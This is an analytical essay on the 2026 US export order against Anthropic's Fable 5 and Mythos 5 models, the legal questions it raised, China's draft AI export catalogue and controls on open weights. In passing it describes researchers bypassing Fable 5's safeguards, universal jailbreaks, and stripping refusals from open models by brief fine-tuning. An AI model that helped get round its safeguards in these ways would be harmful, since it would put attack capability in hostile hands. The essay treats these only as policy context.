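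Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. It required a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, Americans included. Its older models stayed available.

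The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. An official told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, said that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

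Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. After studying the Amazon report, it tried the same tasks on other models, and many weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of the vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

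Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a lot of money at stake. But its claim is specific enough for others to check, whereas Lutnick did not explain in his letter which military uses the models would enable. If Anthropic is right, the reported bypass gave foreign users only what they could get elsewhere. The share replaced in the break-even formula would then be close to one, so a ban would prevent almost no harm.

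The government could reply that the bypass was worrying because someone who can get a harmless request past the classifiers may later get a harmful one past them, and the model behind them is as capable as Mythos 5. Anthropic concedes that no safeguard is perfect and that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. That is a decent argument for a short pause while engineers examine the flaw, but it doesn't explain why the letter allowed Americans to use a model the government thought unsafe.

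### How it ended

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which Lutnick sent on 26 June. The letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American institutions. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained under export controls.

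The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. The public was without the model for a little under 19 days, though some news reports describe a two-week freeze and others a three-week one.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming and sends them to an older model instead. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work with its testers, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. The order therefore got results, though Anthropic had been working with government testers before it.

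One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5. The San Jose company, which makes software for lawyers, asked a federal court on 23 June to set the order aside, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", CNA reported. Legion dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order, according to Sawicki (2026), so the legal questions remain open.

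### Was the order legal?

The order was lawful only if BIS has the authority to control the models and letting a person use one counts as exporting it. Both conditions are doubtful, especially the second.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it before. The second lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the second provision some factual basis, but calls its use against every foreign person unprecedented. A Canadian who writes legal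 software, for example, has no obvious link to Russian military intelligence. Commerce would have to argue that any foreign user might pass the access on, although any American user might do so too.

The weights are the easiest part of an AI model to treat as an export. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them "the actual technology item itself". But the weights of a hosted model never leave the developer's servers, so a control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign engineers and almost none of its customers.

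The BIS opinions of 2009 and 2014, which put rented computing and cloud software outside US export rules (the EAR), suggest that a customer who uses a hosted model does not receive the model itself. In a third opinion, from 2011, BIS said that a foreign employee who maintains a cloud provider's servers does not receive a deemed export of the customers' files by doing so. Learn Export Compliance's *What happens in the cloud stays in the cloud* notes that showing the employee other controlled technology can still require a licence.

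None of the three concerned a system that can write an attack program on request. But companies had relied on them for years, and Mayer Brown found them still posted on the BIS website in June.

BIS also wrote in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not release it. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that, by the same reasoning, the possibility of copying a model by studying its answers should not make access to the model a controlled release.

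The government has a stronger argument for controlling a model's outputs than for controlling the model itself. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some outputs that would help a cyberattack. A working exploit sent to a user in Moscow has crossed a border. But the letter required a licence for the models as a whole, which included harmless uses such as translating a recipe for a user in Madrid. To justify that, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous outputs from the rest.

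Calling access a release also creates a problem for the government, because published software is exempt from the EAR. If every user of Fable 5 receives the model, Anthropic had arguably published it to hundreds of millions of people before the letter arrived, whereas if users do not receive it, nothing was exported. Commerce could answer that software is published only if recipients are free to pass it on, and Anthropic's customers are not. The argument also would not apply to Mythos 5, which was never open to the public.

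Procedure was also in dispute. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether Lutnick had followed the 2018 Act's process of interagency review and public notice for emerging technologies. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). Challenging this in court would have been hard, because the Act exempts BIS from most of the usual grounds for judicial review. Legion would have had to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers altogether.

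The House passed Michael Lawler's Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Lawler told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill is some evidence that existing law does not cover remote access, but it is not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm powers an agency already claims.

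The House members who spoke for the bill were mostly worried about rented chips, but its text covers any "item" under US jurisdiction that a foreign person uses over a network, if the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could seriously threaten national security. If a court regarded a model's weights as such an item, it could apply this to a chatbot. The Senate version covers access through cloud infrastructure, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that it defines even that too narrowly. If Congress wants to license hosted models, it would do better to name them than to leave a judge to decide whether a law about data centres includes them.

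Treasury sanctions may not solve the problem. The sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services, but the statute behind them forbids controls on "informational materials", a phrase that arguably includes what a chatbot writes. Judging by the published arguments, the order that Lutnick issued was probably too broad to survive in court, though one limited to dangerous outputs or to users in a few hostile countries might have survived.

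### Nationality is a poor filter

The operator of an online service usually has a customer's email address, payment card details and approximate location, but none of these reveals citizenship. A Chinese student in Boston and her American flatmate connect from the same place. A French engineer with US permanent residency counts as American under the rules, while his colleague on a work visa does not. To tell them apart, a developer would have to collect passports or residence papers from every customer, including Americans, and protect those documents from theft.

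A ban on foreign users would also miss the people it is meant to stop. An intelligence service can pay an American to open an account, or break into an existing one. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 100 million foreign users and that 1,000 of them work for hostile services. The ban would turn away about 100,000 harmless customers for each spy. A user's requests are much more informative than their nationality, and a developer can see them without checking passports.

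Restricting access by nationality is also difficult for business customers, because one account may serve a whole company. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. An American bank, for example, would have to prevent Indian programmers on work visas from using a tool that their teammates use all day. It might well choose a slightly weaker model to avoid the trouble.

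AI developers depend heavily on foreign researchers. Rozenshtein points out that the order could have barred some of the people best able to repair the flaw. The letter of 26 June dealt with this by approving organisations together with their foreign staff. The organisation is a more sensible unit of control, because an employer knows its employees, can discipline them and has something to lose. However, this approach doesn't help customers that aren't on the list.

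Many of those customers were in allied countries. European officials complained to Semafor about their new dependence on decisions in Washington, and IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes renewed calls abroad for technological independence. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since the shutdown hit Americans just as hard. But a hospital in Lyon that loses its model mid-project has reason to keep a substitute ready, whatever Washington intended.

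William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that buyers may turn to other suppliers, as they did with satellites. Switching is easier for hosted models than for most controlled goods. Replacing a lithography machine takes years, but a programmer can often redirect the same request to another company's model in an afternoon.

### Copying a model through its answers

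The most persuasive reason to treat access as a kind of export is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation lets a developer acquire some of the behaviour that a competitor paid to develop, although it takes a very large number of answers and does not give the developer the competitor's weights. The technique is legitimate, and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

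In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it had identified the developers from IP addresses, request metadata and information from other companies. The same month OpenAI told a congressional committee that people linked to DeepSeek had been disguising their access to OpenAI's models. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the developers they accused and favour tighter controls on China. Outsiders have not been able to examine the full records.

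Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Assuming 1,000 tokens each, all 16 million exchanges would contain 16 billion tokens, about 0.05 per cent of a training run on 33 trillion. Distillation on this scale therefore cannot replace ordinary training, but it could still help a good deal in the last stages, when developers use much smaller sets of carefully chosen examples to teach a model to write code or work through a problem. How much it helped these three companies is unknown.

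Critics replied that Anthropic had trained its own models on other people's writing. In 2025, the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Their charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't affect whether distillation spreads dangerous abilities.

A nationality rule would have done little to stop any of this. Anthropic did not sell Claude in China at the time, so the accused companies had already got past a ban based on location. A limit on each account would not work either, because 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average only about 670 each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The developer has to notice that thousands of accounts are sending related questions, are paid for in similar ways or connect through the same intermediary, and can then close them together.

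Distillation also gives weak support to the legal theory behind the June order, because a user who asks one question learns almost nothing about how to rebuild the model. Millions of coordinated questions can reveal much more, and Congress could plausibly define this bulk extraction as a transfer of technology. Such a law would not restrict ordinary customers.

### Letting in some users first

A developer can admit a few vetted users first and widen access later, instead of banning foreigners. By the end of June 2026, both leading American developers were doing this, with varying amounts of government involvement.

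| Arrangement | Who gets in | Who decides | What trade is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 12 June | In practice nobody | Commerce Department | All use of both models |
| Mythos 5 from 26 June | Over 100 US institutions and their staff | Commerce Department | Sales to everyone else, including foreign partners |
| GPT-5.6 at launch | A small group of partners | OpenAI, at the government's request | Early sales to everyone else |
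| Fable 5 from 1 July | The general public, worldwide | Anthropic | Requests that the classifiers block |

Staged access gives defenders time to act before attackers get a similar tool. Mythos had found 23,019 software issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026). If open-weight models match a leading model's cyber skills within four to seven months, as the AI Security Institute found, defenders have roughly that long to fix what it finds. When an American partner repairs a widely used program, a bank in Seoul without access is also safer once it installs the update. But nobody will have used Mythos to check the bank's own software unless the bank, or someone working for it, is a partner.

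Vetting harms trade even when every decision is reasonable. A German security company that competes with an American one on the list may lose contracts because its rival has a better tool. Large institutions are also easier to vet than small ones, so a small firm with good engineers may wait longest. But most customers don't need the restricted version. In September Anthropic released an improved Fable to the public but kept the corresponding Mythos for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. If the safeguards work, foreign customers of the public version lose only some help with security work and the answers to harmless requests that the classifiers block by mistake.

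Who draws up the list matters as much as its length. A developer knows its customers, but it earns money by admitting them and cannot see classified intelligence. American officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. A government may know more about such links, but it can also use the list to reward friends and punish critics. In June, people were bound to suspect the administration of doing this because Anthropic was already fighting it in court. The administration had blacklisted the company for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order.

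OpenAI's experience suggests that the government's concern extended beyond Anthropic. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to partners that Semafor describes as government-approved, although the company's own statement said only that it had shared their names with the government. The government made only a request of OpenAI, whereas its order to Anthropic carried criminal penalties. An executive order of 2 June had made cooperation on new models voluntary, but a company may not feel free to refuse after seeing a competitor's product disappear overnight.

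Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release if a law sets out a fair and transparent process. Mayer Brown suggests a more modest step, in which BIS could use its existing powers to publish a technical description of the models that worry it and place them in a temporary category for items not yet on the control list. Developers would then know before a release whether they needed permission, and foreign customers could see that the same test applied to every company. But the test would need frequent revision. According to Anthropic, a Chinese competitor already offered the ability that set off the June order, so a threshold set at that level would have restricted American sales without keeping the ability from anyone.

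## What can be controlled once a model's weights are published?

Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 in June 2026 because the weights were on its own servers. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which within a day replaced Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights by 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Neither Moonshot nor any government can switch off the copies that people download. Removing the weights from a download site only prevents new downloads from that site, and anyone who already has a copy can share it.

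### The US exemption for published weights

Weights that anyone can download seem to qualify for the US exemption for published material, as long as recipients are free to pass them on. The conditions some developers attach, such as a ban on certain uses or a fee for large businesses, probably don't disqualify the weights, because they limit what users do with the model rather than who can have a copy. A developer that decides case by case who may download a model has a weaker claim to the exemption.

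The exemption covers the published weights but not everything people do with them. If an American company trains Kimi K3 further on its own engineering records and does not publish the new weights, sending them abroad is an export, although most destinations would not require a licence. An American who helps a Chinese military-intelligence unit adapt Kimi K3 may also need a licence for the help, even though the model is exempt.

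The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added an export control specifically for model weights, ECCN 4E091. It applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it excluded all open-weight models, and closed models less powerful than the best open one, even if they were trained above the threshold. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could send controlled weights to most destinations without a licence.

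The control would therefore have covered fewer models whenever someone published a better one. If Kimi K3 outperformed an American closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the American weights would no longer have needed a licence. That was sensible, because a spy has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. But it would have let foreign developers determine how much an American rule covered, and officials would have had to decide which model was more powerful even though benchmarks often rank models differently.

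According to Morrison Foerster, BIS never enforced this control and removed it in November 2026. The US control list now has no entry for AI weights, open or closed.

### The remaining chokepoints

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Export controls could still work if applied before release, or to the computing power needed to run the model, the services that host it, or its commercial use.

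A government can block all public access to a model only before its release, when few people hold the weights and the government knows which company to talk to. US export rules exempt published material, and uploading the weights publishes them, so the exemption seems to take effect just when BIS would want to intervene. To stop a release, BIS would probably have to write an exception to this exemption for weights, as it has for some encryption software and files for making guns.

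The US government does not seem to be using this chokepoint. In August 2026 the White House finished its voluntary framework for reviewing new models, and leaked details suggest it excludes open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. This looks backwards, since a developer can withdraw a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous but can't withdraw published weights. Tech Brew suggests the administration may want more American open models to compete with Chinese ones. The US could not have used such a review to delay a Chinese release anyway.

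Restricting computing power does little to stop a single user from running a published model. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least ten of them, or in practice two servers with eight chips each. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, renting both servers costs $48 an hour, which a criminal gang could easily afford. Many smaller open models run on one gaming graphics card.

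The US rule on remote access would not prevent this, because its threshold of about 750 H200s is enough to run 46 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. The rule also would not apply to a gang with a front company in, say, Spain.

Limits on computing power hinder large-scale use more than small-scale use. A government that wanted to run 5,000 copies of a model to read its citizens' messages would need 80,000 H200 chips, roughly the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. Chip controls can make such surveillance slower and more expensive even if the model is free, but they cannot stop a small group that needs only one copy.

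Hosting services are easier to regulate than people who run their own copies. Most businesses don't own the servers that a very large model requires, so they rent access to the model from a cloud company. That company can check its customers, block dangerous requests and remove the model, much as the developer of a closed model can. But someone planning an attack can avoid these checks by renting servers and installing the model themselves, so rules for hosting services control ordinary customers better than dangerous ones.

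The Trump administration has reportedly considered putting Moonshot on the Entity List and issuing an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. Listing would restrict what Moonshot can buy from the United States, but it would not by itself forbid Americans to download Moonshot's models. American companies would have to be more careful about sending Moonshot controlled technology to help improve a model. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

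Governments can also restrict commercial use, for instance by banning a model from public contracts or from products sold to banks. Companies with assets to lose will mostly obey. Such a ban could protect a bank from a hidden flaw in a Chinese model, or keep a country from becoming dependent on one supplier. It does almost nothing to prevent proliferation, because a hacker does not sell a product that an inspector can examine. It also denies the model's benefits to the people least likely to misuse it.

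### China's draft controls

China's developers publish most of the leading open-weight models, so the Chinese government has more power than any other to control such models before their release. In July 2026 President Xi urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, but he also warned about the technology's risks. By then the Commerce Ministry was reportedly discussing export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*.

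On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six proposed bans and 17 licence requirements among those 23. In recent years the government has mostly used the catalogue for processing and manufacturing technology in industries that China dominates, such as rare earths and batteries.

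The entry on large models would require a licence to export a model's "core technology" if the model meets any of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten at the time of export.

Core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, the model's design, and methods for training or running it efficiently.

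No released Chinese model was known to meet the training-operations test when the draft appeared. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, found four that meet the parameter test: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Judging by its name, the last has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses about 95 billion of them for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. The parameter test therefore covers large Chinese models that the training-operations test would miss.

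A developer could avoid the parameter test by keeping its models just under 2 trillion parameters, but few leading developers are likely to want to do so for long. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) have models near or above 1 trillion parameters, and Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

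The top-ten test is much vaguer. It counts overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency and how often people around the world use a model, without specifying whose rankings apply. A cheap, mediocre model could qualify because it is popular. A developer might not know whether it needs a licence until the day of release, since a competitor's launch can push its model out of the top ten.

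Separate entries in the draft would ban exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive legal category, and require licences for those trained on "important data", which could harm national security or the economy if it leaked. The Straits Times describes training on important data as an additional condition of the 2-trillion-parameter test, but the law firms list it separately, which would bring more models under control.

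Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that the important-data entry does not cover a model if such data make up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training data. The model must also not substantially improve research in the sensitive field or reproduce the data in its answers, and the developer must take the necessary security measures. Important data that anyone can lawfully obtain do not count. A model that meets these conditions still needs a licence if it has more than 2 trillion parameters.

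The draft also distinguishes between attacking computers and finding their flaws. It would ban the export of AI technology that writes and disguises malicious code, if the technology passes set thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporting technology that helps find vulnerabilities would require a licence instead. This division is more careful than the one the Wassenaar members made in 2013, though the same model can often do both.

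### Open releases and services under the draft

The Chinese government wants its companies to keep selling AI abroad. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and The Straits Times explain that the draft's restrictions therefore depend largely on how a model leaves the country. The table shows how the draft would apply to a model that meets one of the three tests.

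| What the Chinese developer does | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an app, website or programming interface | No licence |
| Supplies a light version that runs on a customer's device | No licence |
| Shares weights that are already public | No licence |
| Publishes the weights of a new model | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Runs the model in its own data centre abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
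| Supplies unpublished weights to a foreign cloud company | Licence |
| Sells unpublished source code or training methods | Licence |

Kimi K3 is large enough to be covered, but its published weights are exempt. Moonshot would still need a licence to sell a foreign company the unpublished methods it used to train the model. A foreign cloud company could download the public weights and host them without approval from anyone in China, so the restriction on foreign hosting mainly affects models whose weights are unpublished.

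The draft's treatment of new open releases is its least certain part. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that a ministry spokesperson said licences for open-source AI would be cleared immediately on filing. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, replied that it was unclear what this would mean in practice. Even if licences were automatic, the ministry would learn what a company was about to publish, and officials could later make approval less automatic. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, similarly reads the draft as a demonstration that Beijing could stop the supply of open models if it chose to.

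China's proposal uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the abandoned American control, which would have restricted closed weights but not open ones. China would instead require companies to get permission before publishing a leading model's weights, while keeping closed models easy to sell as services.

One part of the announcement has been binding since 16 October. Companies must register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the 40 listed technologies, even if the export began before that date. This applies when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign company take control of it, and the ministry can add other cases. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing model weights as an example.

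The third case follows a dispute over Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it, but Chinese regulators had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the new catalogue, they could require an export licence for such a sale.

It isn't clear whether a company must register before posting weights online. An open licence does authorise foreigners to use the model, and the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases, according to ChinaTalk. A cautious developer would register, so the ministry would learn a lot about planned releases before deciding the final rules.

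### After the consultation closed

The public comment period closed on 15 November. On 3 December, *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described the changes as a proposal. The registration duty stays in force until a final catalogue replaces it.

Developers have become more careful about what they release. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Tencent reduced the offensive cyber skills of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba introduced its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

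The draft gives companies a good reason to do this. The automatic licences cover only restricted technologies, not prohibited ones, so a model that could write sufficiently dangerous attack code might be impossible to publish legally. But the timing does not prove that the draft caused the change. Z.ai had already reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before publishing it in August, and Alibaba can charge for access to a model whose weights it keeps. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said models' cyber abilities were approaching the point where they could do real harm, which would worry a developer under any export rules.

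### What open weights are worth

Open weights make AI cheaper because any company can host the same model and hosts compete on price, whereas the developer of a closed model sets its price. A customer can also adapt an open model to its own work without sending its records to another company. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter, stresses this control over data and the freedom to change suppliers. These benefits are real, although the letter's signatories have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models.

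Open models also benefit researchers, who can look inside a model, change one part of it and see what happens, or repeat an experiment years later on the same version.

For many governments, the main attraction of open weights is independence. At a G7 summit in June, President Macron warned of the damage if the United States could turn off the switch "from one day to the next". A hospital in Lyon that runs an open model on its own servers would have been unaffected when Fable 5 went offline. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose how they work, 23 build on an existing open model, including four that also build from scratch. The other 17 only build from scratch.

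The think tank CFG warns that Europeans who rely uncritically on Chinese open models would only exchange one dependency for another. The new dependency is milder because Beijing can't take back models it has already released, even if it withholds new ones. It could still become serious within a year or two, because a hospital or ministry that receives no new versions falls behind as other models improve. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October 2026, treats China's draft as a sign that the country may be moving away from its long support for openness, and considers what this would mean for countries that want AI of their own. Countries that build on Chinese models and lack the computing power to train replacements are the most exposed.

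Open models can also help defenders. A company investigating a break-in may be unwilling to send its confidential code and network records to an outside provider, and a closed model may refuse to analyse malicious software. In July Nvidia and partners including Microsoft, IBM and the security company CrowdStrike formed an alliance to develop open security tools for this kind of work. Attackers can use open models too. In October CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. The report is clear evidence of misuse, but it doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without the model.

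### Safeguards that users can remove

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, close accounts and add new filters, as Anthropic did before restoring Fable 5. None of this works on a copy that someone else runs. Filters outside the model don't come with the weights, and a user can weaken the model's own refusals by training it briefly on examples in which it complies. CFG says removing the safeguards takes minimal effort, which is fair for someone with basic programming skills.

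Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, because a user then has to teach the model the missing skills instead of removing a refusal. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this balanced cost and effectiveness well, but not perfectly. A determined group can collect the missing material itself. Developers also can't remove everything a cyberattacker might use without making the model worse at ordinary programming and at fixing flaws.

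Because nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, testing it before release is more valuable than testing a hosted one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a three-month test delays $30 million of benefits and catches half of the models that would each otherwise do $5 billion of harm. The test is worthwhile if more than 1.2 per cent of models are that harmful. If the developer could withdraw the model after a tenth of the harm, as with a hosted model, the threshold would rise to 12 per cent. A government might therefore reasonably leave most hosted models alone and still want to examine an open one.

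*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release that depend on a rigorous assessment of each model's risks. A developer could first give a model to outside testers, then offer it as a service, and publish the weights only if nothing serious went wrong. Z.ai did part of this with GLM-5.3 when it warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before the release.

On current evidence, a general ban on open weights would do more harm than good. The benefits of open weights are widespread, while the documented harms are mostly cyberattacks of a kind that also happen without AI, and the best biology trial found no clear advantage for novices using models from mid-2025. The case for restriction gets stronger as models improve. A model that allowed one person to do catastrophic damage would be a bad candidate for open release, even if it were useful to everyone else, because the release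 could not be undone.

### Are model weights speech?

An American law that required permission to publish weights would face a First Amendment challenge. The encryption cases of the 1990s suggest that source code can be protected expression, but they left much unsettled, and the argument is harder to make for weights. Programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another. Nobody can read trillions of numbers that way, and most people who download weights want a working tool. But researchers do publish weights to communicate results, and other researchers learn from studying them.

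*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible, because a court could strike down a system without them just when the government needed it.

The Supreme Court set out suitable protections in 1965, in a case about film censorship. A censor had to decide quickly, go to court to justify a ban, and get a prompt ruling from a judge. For model weights, similar protections would mean a published test for which models are dangerous, a deadline of perhaps a few weeks, and approval by default if officials missed it. The letter that BIS sent Anthropic in June included none of these protections. A similar order against publishing a model would be even more vulnerable to a legal challenge than one against selling access to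 it.

Restrictions on Chinese models raise a related problem. Moonshot cannot claim First Amendment rights for what it publishes from Beijing, but Americans have some right to receive foreign publications. The exemption for "informational materials" in US sanctions law might also protect model weights. A rule for cloud companies that charge customers to run a model would probably be easier to defend than a ban on downloading it.

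### When another country publishes an equal model

A country that stops its own developers from publishing weights prevents little harm if an equally good model is available elsewhere. In the break-even formula, the share replaced would be close to one, since copying costs nothing and the new supplier can't run out of copies. If the United States had banned the publication of any model as capable as Kimi K3, foreign users would have downloaded Kimi K3, and American developers would have lost those customers and any influence over the safeguards.

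In late 2024, Chinese open-weight models handled under 2 per cent of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. By 2026 they handled about 61 per cent of the text processed by its top models, according to Lawfare. OpenRouter's customers are mostly people who like to compare models, so the figure exaggerates the Chinese share of overall AI use, but it is still good evidence that customers will switch when a cheap alternative is available.

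Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues against export controls on open models. The argument is persuasive if only the United States imposes them. The same reasoning applies to China. If Beijing withheld the best Chinese weights while American companies published theirs, the main effect would be that Chinese developers would lose foreign users. Each government therefore has a reason to restrict dangerous releases only if the other does too.

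An agreement between the two would cover most of the developers that could publish a leading model today. It would have to be narrow, such as a shared test for a few extreme cyber and biological abilities, because neither side will give up a commercial advantage in ordinary models. Each could check the other's compliance fairly easily, since a published model is visible to everyone.

Even a joint control would only delay the spread of dangerous abilities. Suppose a model with such an ability now takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and that number falls by two-thirds each year. After three years it would take about 7 × 10²³ operations, which a developer with 1,000 H200s could complete in about three weeks. By then companies in many other countries could train and publish such a model, and the agreement would keep working only if all of their governments joined.
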